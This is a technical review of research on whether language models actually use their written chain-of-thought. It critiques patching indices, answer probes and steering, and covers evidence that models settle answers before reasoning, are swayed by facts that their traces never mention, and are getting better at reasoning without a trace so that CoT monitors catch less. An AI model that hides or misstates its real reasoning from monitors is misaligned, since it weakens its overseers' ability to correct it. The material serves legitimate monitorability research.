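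$$\mathrm{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\mathrm{trace}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{control}})}{\max(\Delta_{\mathrm{trace}} + \Delta_{\mathrm{control}},\ \varepsilon)}$$

The bypass score is 1 − CMI. Two floors deal with very small effects. The first, $\varepsilon$, prevents division by a number close to zero. The second is the minimum sum of the two drops, and the index counts as zero if the sum is below it. The first version of the paper sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.000001, while *Bypassing the Rationale* uses floors of 0.0001 and 0.001.

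Suppose the trace patch lowers the answer's log-probability by 0.8 and the control patch lowers it by 0.2. The index is (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6, and the trace patch has cut the answer's probability to 45% of its former value. Drops of 0.008 and 0.002 also give 0.6, although the trace patch lowers the probability by less than 1%. The index reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the control drop is zero and the trace drop exceeds the floors. It therefore measures how specific an effect is to the trace, not how large it is, and a bypass score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of the computation avoided the trace.

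### Eight short problems

The first version reports an eight-item pilot on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The researchers wrote the traces themselves, and three of the traces lead to wrong answers. The table gives each item's index, averaged over layers.

| Question | Answer scored | CMI |
|---|---|---|
| (23 + 17) × 3 | 120 | 0.080 |
| (15 − 7) × 4 | 32 | 0.000 |
| (9 + 8) × 2 | 38 (wrong) | 0.125 |
| Alice is older than Bob, Bob than Carol: who is oldest? | Alice | 0.367 |
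| Same question | Bob (wrong) | 0.564 |
| Which of three mislabelled boxes holds which fruit? | The full solution | 0.000 |
| Which country has Paris as its capital? | France | 0.000 |
| Same question | Paraguay (wrong) | 0.000 |

The answer that Bob is the oldest scores highest, and only the trace supports it, since nothing in the question suggests it. The model could know that Paris is in France without any trace, so a zero is plausible there. Paraguay also scores zero, even though only the trace supports that answer. Control patches had large effects on the Paraguay and boxes items, so their zeros may only mean that the model was easy to disturb, as Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge.

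A score averaged across layers can hide a few active ones. Both arithmetic items with a score above zero reached an index of 1 in at least one layer. For (9 + 8) × 2, an index of 1 in three of the 24 layers and zero in the rest would give exactly the reported score of 0.125. The summary figures in the text are less reliable than the table. The text gives a mean of 0.166 and a maximum of 0.375, but the eight scores in the table average 0.142 and the largest is 0.564.

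A more serious problem is that the listed prompts already contain the answer. Slightly shortened, the first pair is:

```
With a trace:      What is (23+17)*3?
                   Let's think step by step.
                   23+17=40. 40*3=120.
                   Final answer: 120

Without a trace:   What is (23+17)*3?
                   Final answer: 120
```

The experiment should score "120" where the model has to produce it, right after "Final answer:". The reported probabilities suggest that it scored a second "120" after the first. For France, the log-probability before any patching is −12.3, or about one in 220,000, even though the prompt has just identified Paris as the capital of France. At the right position, the probability should have been close to 1. If the experiment did score a repetition, the model could copy the answer from the line above, which lies outside the patched positions.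 A low index would then not be evidence about how the model solves the problem.

### Which states can stand in for the trace?

In the lookup puzzles, "Dulo" and "Velk" appear in the same step of two similar traces, so it is clear which states correspond. But a run without a trace has no step that corresponds to "23+17=40". *Bypassing the Rationale* matches positions by number, so the state at the twentieth token of one run replaces the state at the twentieth token of the other.

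If the researchers matched the prompts above in this way, "Let's" would get states from "Final answer", and the next few words would get states from the colon and the digits of the answer, 120. The run without a trace would end there, before the position where the calculation begins in the other run. The patch would therefore change the states of the introductory phrase but would have none to replace those of the 40.

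The controls have a related problem. Both prompts begin with the same question, so the states at those positions are identical in the two runs, and swapping them changes nothing. Only control positions after the trace could have an effect, but these have no matching position in the shorter run. Some items did show large control drops, so the procedure must treat some positions differently.

A better source run would contain a trace of the same length and format about another problem. Every position would then have a counterpart, and the experimenter could see whether the answer depends on this particular trace or only on having one. It would also help to compare the unpatched runs with and without the trace, because if the answer is equally likely in both, the trace has little effect for a patch to remove.

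### Scores on larger question sets

*Bypassing the Rationale* reports scores for several models on StrategyQA, ranging from 0.0000 for Qwen3-4B to 0.123 for a Phi mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. The traces are facts supplied with the dataset, not steps the models wrote.

The experiments use only 10 or 20 prompts per task. If two of 20 prompts scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 0.1, so one or two prompts could account for most of the range between models.

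In most models, only a narrow band of layers scores above zero. The rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical, including an active band at layers 29 to 31 of 32. Qwen3-0.6B has only 28 layers (Qwen, 2025), so its row must be wrong. One row was probably copied by mistake.

A band so close to the top would be surprising even for phi-2, since few or no layers remain there to carry a patched state to later tokens. But in the pilot version, the band for Qwen2.5-0.5B on StrategyQA is also near the top, at layers 18 to 24, with the strongest effect around layer 22. These late effects could arise if the patched span included the position that predicts the answer, or if the layer numbers were wrong. The threshold may also contribute, since Sathyanarayanan and colleagues note that it could set small effects in early layers to zero and so make the trace seem to act in later layers than it does.

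DialoGPT-large, a Microsoft model of about 800 million parameters built for conversation, has its band at layers 0 to 2. The researchers suggest that larger models use a trace in early layers and smaller ones use it in the last layers. Two models are too few to establish this, especially since they are so close in size and come from different families. The researchers also mention other possible causes, including how each model splits text into tokens. Patching layers 0 to 2 is also close to swapping the words themselves.

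On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the researchers scored a true and a false answer to each of ten questions, and the index was exactly 0 for 17 of the 20 answers. The highest score was 0.0092, for a false answer, while the true answer to the same question scored 0.0015. The researchers read this difference as evidence that the model was justifying a misconception, but a gap this small on one question is far too little to support that. The test also used random noise instead of states from a run without a trace, and the prompts contained no reasoning beyond the cue to think, so there was no reasoning for the model to bypass.

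*Bypassing the Rationale* used DialoGPT-large for GSM8K. This model was built for conversation, so its scores are weak evidence about whether a model that can solve GSM8K problems uses the numbers in its trace.

*Bypassing the Rationale* also associates training for reasoning with stronger use of the trace, and treats this training as more important than model size. The Qwen3 models fit this poorly, because Qwen trained the small ones on the outputs of larger reasoning models, yet Qwen3-4B scores zero. Training may instead change how many steps a model depends on. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* compares two versions of Qwen3-4B and finds that the one specialised for reasoning depends on many steps rather than a few. When told not to reason, that version still wrote about 575 reasoning tokens on average, compared with about 24 for the other. Telling such a model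 not to reason therefore doesn't produce a clean run without reasoning.

### Does a score near zero mean bypass?

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that a score near zero in a late layer may mean the model has already used the trace. The lookup puzzles support this, since Qwen3-4B followed 76.9% of the patches at layer 8 but not those in the upper layers. An average over all layers would therefore include many scores near zero even for a trace the model relies on.

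This can't fully explain an average of 0.0000. The index is never negative, so every layer must have scored close to zero, including the early ones. The model may not have needed the facts in a StrategyQA trace, because it already knew them or had settled on an answer before the trace. In the lookup puzzles, by contrast, it had to find invented names. Alternatively, the method may have missed a real dependence.

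This replacement could fail to detect information carried by the trace's states, because the question stays in the prompt and can supply the same information. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backup components inside a network usually compensate for only part of a loss, about 70% in one study. Partial compensation would leave a visible drop, but the index would still be zero if the control patch caused an equal drop.

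The index also turns negative effects into zero. If the trace misleads the model, removing its states makes the correct answer more likely, but the formula still gives a bypass score of 1, even though the trace influenced the model.

The threshold can hide a change when the model is very confident. For example, suppose the score for "yes" on a yes-or-no question is 8 points above the score for "no". If a patch reduces this lead to 7, the log-probability of "yes" falls by only 0.0006. With no control drop, a threshold of 0.001 would set the index to zero, even though the patch removed an eighth of the lead. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the difference between two answers' scores to the log-probability of one answer.

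A further text-editing test by Somov and colleagues gives clearer evidence of bypass. When a separate tool computed the result, the Qwen3 models that had often ignored an edited record of a program's steps mostly passed the edited record on to the tool. They could evidently use the record, so they had probably bypassed it before.

### What a fall in probability can show

Suppose the index is high and free of these problems. In the worked example, replacing the states at "B=5" might make the answer 6 much less likely, while patches elsewhere have little effect. This would show that something at those positions helped the model reach 6. It could be the value 5, the link between 5 and the name B, or a signal that the calculation is nearly finished. The source run contains no alternative value, so there is no counterfactual answer to check.

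Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane make this objection to measures of degradation, and their own results illustrate it. Besides the patches that led to the predicted name, up to 19% changed the answer to something else. A measure based on the fall in the original answer's probability would count both kinds of patch as evidence for the trace.

A drop in log-probability is also ambiguous, because the answer "6" can become less likely when the model shifts probability either to "8" or to a word instead of a digit. Comparing the probabilities of "6" and "8" would distinguish these cases, but only if the experimenter had a reason to expect "8".

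Measures that edit the text share some of these limits. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed one step of a trace to a false one, deleted everything after it, and measured the correct answer's lead over the best alternative. If $L$ is this lead, their measure is

$$\mathrm{NLDD} = \frac{L_{\mathrm{original}} - L_{\mathrm{altered}}}{|L_{\mathrm{original}}|} \times 100\%$$

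If the lead falls from 4 to 1, the index is 75%, and if it rises from 4 to 6.1, the index is −52.5%. Gemma-2-9B had an average index of −52.5% on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles on which it was 99% accurate, while Llama-3.1-8B had an average index of 84.3%. Clipping the index at zero would have made Gemma's result look like no effect.

Ye and colleagues interpret the negative value as a sign that Gemma had its answer in advance and that the trace distracted it. But a trace that distracts the model still affects the answer. The deletion may also have caused part of the change, because it removed the later steps as well as the correct version of the altered step. The measure also divides by the original lead, so a few puzzles with very small leads can dominate the average. If the lead grows from 0.1 to 1.1, that puzzle's value is −1,000%. The researchers excluded only puzzles with leads below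 a millionth.

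## Answers settled before the reasoning is written

Ye and colleagues inferred from a change in the answer's lead that Gemma had its answer before it wrote the trace. The idea that an answer is settled in advance combines three claims that each need separate evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The answer can be read from the hidden states before the trace | A probe that predicts what the model will answer on new questions, including its mistakes |
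| Those states cause the answer | A patch to those states that produces the counterfactual answer |
| The trace plays no part | Changes to the trace, with the earlier states left alone, that make no difference to the answer |

The first two claims can be true when the third is false. Suppose a model has to judge whether "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" is plausible, and its hidden states lean towards "no" once it has read the question. It then writes that Messi is a footballer and concludes that the sentence is implausible. A probe could predict the answer before the reasoning is written, and patching the early state might change the answer, but that state could still affect the answer through the written sentence about football.

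When models solved Kudo and colleagues' equations, probes detected almost no sign of the final answer before the trace began. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studied yes-or-no questions, many of which a model can answer without writing any steps.

### Reading the answer before the first step

They tested two Gemma 2 models (2B and 9B) and three Qwen 2.5 models (1.5B, 3B and 7B) on four tasks. The prompt contains four worked examples and ends with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers took the hidden state at the final colon, the last token before the trace, and averaged it separately over training questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The probe is the difference between the averages:

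$$w = \mu_{\mathrm{yes}} - \mu_{\mathrm{no}}$$

For each new question, they measured how closely the hidden state at the colon aligned with $w$. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The order of the options was random, so the probe could not succeed by predicting the letter A or B.

The accuracies below are averages over the five models, and the last column gives the range of their probe scores.

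| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms: does a sentence mix up historical periods? | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Social Chemistry: is an action acceptable? | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Sports Understanding: is a sentence about sport plausible? | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Logical Deduction: does a conclusion follow? | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.688 to 0.878 |

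A probe that only detects the correct answer couldn't reach the highest scores. With a trace, Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 67.2% of the anachronism questions correctly, so a perfect detector of correct answers would score only around 0.7 at predicting this model's answers. The probe scored 0.988. Unless many of the errors were replies without a readable answer, it must also have predicted most of the model's mistakes. This is good evidence that the model's answer can be read in advance.

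On Logical Deduction, where writing steps helps most, the probes are weakest. Cox and colleagues infer that models work out these answers during the trace. The comparison between tasks supports this inference, but the comparison between models on this task does not. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from writing steps, with accuracy rising from 65.4% to 89.6%, and had the highest probe score, 0.878. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest probe score, 0.688. However, the 2B model was right only 62% of the time, and the researchers sampled its output with some randomness. If its answers were partly guesses, no probe could have predicted them well, regardless of when the model settled on them.

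### Dots and misleading traces

To test whether the answer depends on the trace, the researchers took 50 questions that each model had answered correctly on each task. In one test, they replaced the whole trace with "..." and asked for the answer. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits to the model's own trace, such as adding a negation, so that the trace implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table shows how often the answer changed, as a range over the five models.

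| Task | Trace replaced by dots | Misleading trace |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Social Chemistry | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sports Understanding | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logical Deduction | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

Replacing the reasoning trace with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Cox and colleagues conclude that the answer usually doesn't depend on the trace.

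That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures for Logical Deduction. Qwen 2.5 3B answered 83.2% of these questions correctly with a trace and 72.4% without one, so at least 13% of its correct answers should need the trace. Yet substituting dots changed none of the 50 answers. The dots test keeps the reasoning in the four worked examples, while the accuracy test removes it, and Cox and colleagues think this probably makes the dots test easier. How much a model seems to need its trace can therefore depend on the rest of the prompt.

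The anachronism results show that a model can do without a trace and still be influenced by it. The probes predicted the answers almost perfectly, and replacing the trace with dots rarely changed them, but a misleading trace changed more than half in every model. Cox and colleagues argue that the models form an answer beforehand but can still give it up. In an ordinary run, the trace agrees with that early answer, so either could be enough to produce the final one. The addition traces also showed this kind of partial reliance, with GPT-OSS-20B drawing on several sources for the same number.

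### Steering towards the opposite answer

To test the causal claim, the researchers steered the models along the probe direction. At the layer where the probe worked best, they changed the hidden state $x_t$ of every token $t$ after the prompt:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The experiments pushed correct answers towards the opposite option, using strengths up to 20. As a control, they steered with random vectors of the same length as $w$ and at right angles to it.

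In the paper's flip-rate curves, the probe direction flipped more answers than the random directions in every combination of model and task. The difference was clearest in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B because random directions flipped fewer answers there, not because the probe direction was unusually effective. In the smaller models, random directions flipped many answers, with rates usually levelling off near 50%, the rate that guessing between two options would produce. At high strengths, the models also increasingly failed to give a readable answer.

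GPT-5-mini then sorted the traces that had led to steered, wrong answers. Two of its categories resemble reasoning written to fit an answer:

- **False premise:** The steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about Messi was plausible.
- **Non sequitur:** The model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

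In a random sample of 200 traces, 108 were labelled as having both a false premise and a conclusion that doesn't follow, 47 as having only a false premise, and 40 as having only a non sequitur. Steering therefore often damaged the reasoning in general, and did so more often as its strength increased. The remaining five traces were labelled "sound", which should be impossible for a wrong answer. When GPT-5-mini labelled the sample again, 81.5% of the labels stayed the same.

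Cox and colleagues argue that the false premises are evidence against a general breakdown, because the model has to produce a falsehood that supports the new answer. They argue that the non sequiturs are evidence against a different explanation, in which steering changes the trace and the trace then changes the answer. Under that explanation, a correct trace should still lead to a correct answer, but in the non sequiturs it does not.

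But the steering also acts on the tokens where the model states its answer. Steering could leave the sentence about limes intact and push the last word from "yes" to "no", without any early decision. The false premises are also ambiguous, because a push towards "plausible" at every token could make the model write that Messi plays basketball, and the answer could then follow from that sentence in the normal way. To check this, an experimenter could give the sentence about basketball to an unsteered model as text. If that model also answered "plausible", the written premise would be enough to explain the flip.

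A more basic problem is that the experiment never changes the state whose influence is in question, because the probe reads the state at the colon and the steering starts with the next token. The experiment shows that adding the direction $w$ throughout the trace affects the answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of this effect may come from the answer tokens, and they leave open whether the steering changed an early decision.

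What the direction represents is also uncertain. The researchers translated it into lists of the words most associated with it and found some fitting ones, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. They suggest that it stands for a general concept like implausibility, but the lists also contain unrelated fragments such as "amsmath" and "MLLoader".

The same method had little success with GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning model from the addition experiments. Probe scores were considerably lower than in the other models on every task except anachronisms, where probes predicted the answer before the trace with scores above 0.9. Even on that task, steering along the probe's direction flipped hardly more answers than steering along random directions. Cox and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning makes such models rely more on the tokens of the trace.

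### Separating the direct effect from the effect through the trace

A cleaner experiment would change the state before the trace and nothing else. Let $P(s, T)$ be the probability of "yes" when the early state is $s$ and the trace is $T$. The receiving run has the state $s_0$ and the trace $T_0$. The patch puts in $s_1$, taken from a question that the model answers differently, and if the model then writes freely, it produces the trace $T_1$. Three effects can be measured:

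$$\text{total} = P(s_1, T_1) - P(s_0, T_0)$$

$$\text{direct} = P(s_1, T_0) - P(s_0, T_0)$$

$$\text{mediated} = P(s_0, T_1) - P(s_0, T_0)$$

The direct effect is how much the answer changes when the experimenter changes the early state but holds the original trace fixed. If the early state determines the answer and the trace has no influence on it, the direct effect should be about as large as the total effect. If the early state works by influencing what the model writes, the direct effect should be close to zero and the mediated effect large. The direct and mediated effects need not add up to the total, because either route alone may be enough to change the answer.

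Patching only the colon could miss an early answer, since the question's tokens may also hold it. If the experimenter fixes only the words of $T_0$, the model recomputes their hidden states, which can pass on information from the patched prompt. Fixing those hidden states as well prevents this.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues made both measurements in October 2026, in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They changed one detail of a question and measured how its influence reached the answer, rather than patching in a settled answer. Their main example is a medical task in which Qwen3-8B reads 22 facts about a patient, such as age and laboratory values, and chooses one of ten thyroid diagnoses. To find a fact's total effect, they sampled 1,000 traces with and without the sentence stating it and compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis.

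For two of the facts, they measured the direct effect as follows:

1. The model wrote a trace for the version without the sentence.
2. The researchers interrupted the trace at 20 evenly spaced points, added "The final answer is:", and read the probability of each diagnosis. They chose the earliest point after which the most probable diagnosis no longer changed.
3. At that point, they replaced the stored keys and values of the prompt with those from the version that includes the sentence, and kept those of the trace.
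4. The model processed one more token, the last before the answer, and the researchers read the probability of the correct diagnosis again.

This replacement covers every layer, unlike the single-layer patches in the lookup puzzles. The table gives the direct effect as a share of the total effect.

| Fact about the patient | Trace's words and hidden states fixed | Only the trace's words fixed |
|---|---|---|
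| Sex | 7% | 8% |
| Whether there is a query about thyroxine use | 14% | 22% |

For thyroxine, the difference between 14% and 22% suggests that some of the influence passed through the trace's hidden states without changing any words. For sex, there was hardly any difference. Most of the total effect is missing from both columns, so that part apparently depended on the model writing a different trace. Bürger and colleagues conclude that the model largely could not apply these facts separately from its written reasoning.

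Someone reading the traces would still not have noticed the influence. Mentioning the patient's sex affected at least 19% of the correct answers, and mentioning the thyroxine query affected at least 24%, but the reasoning in the traces almost never used either fact. Normal laboratory values differ between men and women, so the model may apply a different range without saying why.

We can learn little about easy questions from these direct effects. The researchers included only cases in which the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time without a trace, which rules out answers settled in advance. They also had just 13 patients for sex and 14 for thyroxine, all with the same diagnosis. Their measure could miss some direct influence, because the prompt has only one token in which to affect the answer and because, as with the mediation index, probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly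 change. Running the same procedure on Cox and colleagues' anachronism questions, where probes work almost perfectly, would be a much better test of whether a settled answer bypasses the trace.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

An answer settled before the steps are written can also determine what those steps are. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how features inside a model influence each other. In one of its case studies, cited by Cox and colleagues, the model took its answer from a suggestion in the prompt and worked backwards to steps that would lead to it.

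In the earlier equations, this would be as if the user added "I think A is 9" to "A=1+B, B=2+3" and the model wrote "B=8" to make A equal 9. Patching could detect this. If the experimenter replaced the states at the suggested 9 with those of a 7, a model that works backwards from the suggested answer should write "B=6", while one that works forwards should write "B=5" in both cases. The test doesn't depend on the final answer because the counterfactual value appears in an intermediate step.

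When Bürger and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B multiple-choice questions with a hint, the models sometimes chose the hinted option when they wrote a reasoning trace but almost never when they didn't. The hint influenced these answers, but they can't have been settled before the trace began.

### Steps that seem to contribute nothing

A trace may also mix steps that affect the answer with steps that don't. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored each step by slightly changing the numbers in it. They call a step decorative if the change barely affects the answer.

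They cut the trace off after the step, add "The final result is", and read the probability of $y^*$, the answer the model gives after its full trace. Let $s$ be the step, $s'$ the version with changed numbers, $C$ the preceding steps and $C'$ those steps with changed numbers. The score is

$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')\big|\Big)$$

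The first difference shows whether the step is needed when the earlier steps are intact. The second shows whether the step can lead to the answer when they are not, which helps when either of two steps could supply the same information.

On MATH, nearly 60% of steps scored 0.005 or less in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Decorative steps often came between high-scoring steps, and some were checks in which the model appeared to verify its own work.

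The score probably overstates how many steps are decorative, because the model has to answer immediately after each one. In Zhu and colleagues' multiplication of 8493 by 8877, for example, the first carry is 2. A model that can't multiply such numbers without a trace has almost no chance of giving the correct product immediately after that step, whether the carry is left at 2 or changed to 4. The step would score close to zero, even though the next line uses the carry. This bias would also help explain why later steps score higher on average.

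Zhao and colleagues have better evidence from deleting steps. In Nemotron3-Super-120B, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. So the model can often answer without the low-scoring steps if it has the others. But the remaining steps may restate results from the deleted ones, and the last steps often contain the answer, so the deleted steps may still have mattered while the model was writing its reasoning.

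They also steered the model's hidden states, using the difference between the average states of high-scoring and low-scoring steps as the direction. When the model had ignored the altered numbers in a step and answered correctly, they added this direction to the hidden states of that step's tokens at one layer. If steering makes the model use the step, the answer should become wrong. When the altered step had misled the model, they subtracted the direction to see whether the answer became correct. The table shows how often this worked on MATH.

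| Model | Correct to wrong | Random direction | Wrong to correct | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 49.8% | 2.0% | 69.2% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 14.0% | 5.0% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Nemotron | 59.5% | 21.5% | 56.3% | 44.6% |

This is more precise than steering the whole trace because it targets one step instead of every token after the prompt. In Qwen-2.5, it has a far larger effect than random directions do. In Llama-3.1, however, random directions worked nearly as well for making the model ignore a step, perhaps because any disturbance makes the altered numbers harder to use. All these rates are for the best layer, which biases them upward.

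The "correct to wrong" test counts any wrong answer, not only the counterfactual one, so patching may cause some of these flips just by disturbing the model's computation.

### Frontier models that need fewer written steps

The models in these experiments are mostly small, and the difficulty at which a problem requires a trace changes as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks this when it tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026).

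One of the tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

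In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers found that models reason better without a trace when their base model has a lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes to the architecture also improve this ability. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up, but they call the ability to reason without a trace an imperfect measure of that difficulty.

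A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence for the link with perplexity. It also cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers more than once. The argument that long chains of dependent steps have to go through the written text assumes a fixed number of layers per token. Looping fits more steps between two tokens, so a looped transformer may not need to write intermediate results that an ordinary transformer would have to write.

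These tests measure behaviour and involve no patching. They show that a model can reach an answer without writing steps, which makes post-hoc reasoning possible on harder problems than before, but not that the model settles its answer first when it does write a trace. It might still use the written values, as models did in Cox and colleagues' experiments, where a misleading trace changed answers the models could give without one. Patching GPT-6 Astra's trace could show whether it does, but this would require access to the model's hidden states and problems much harder than the short sums and lookups in most patching experiments.
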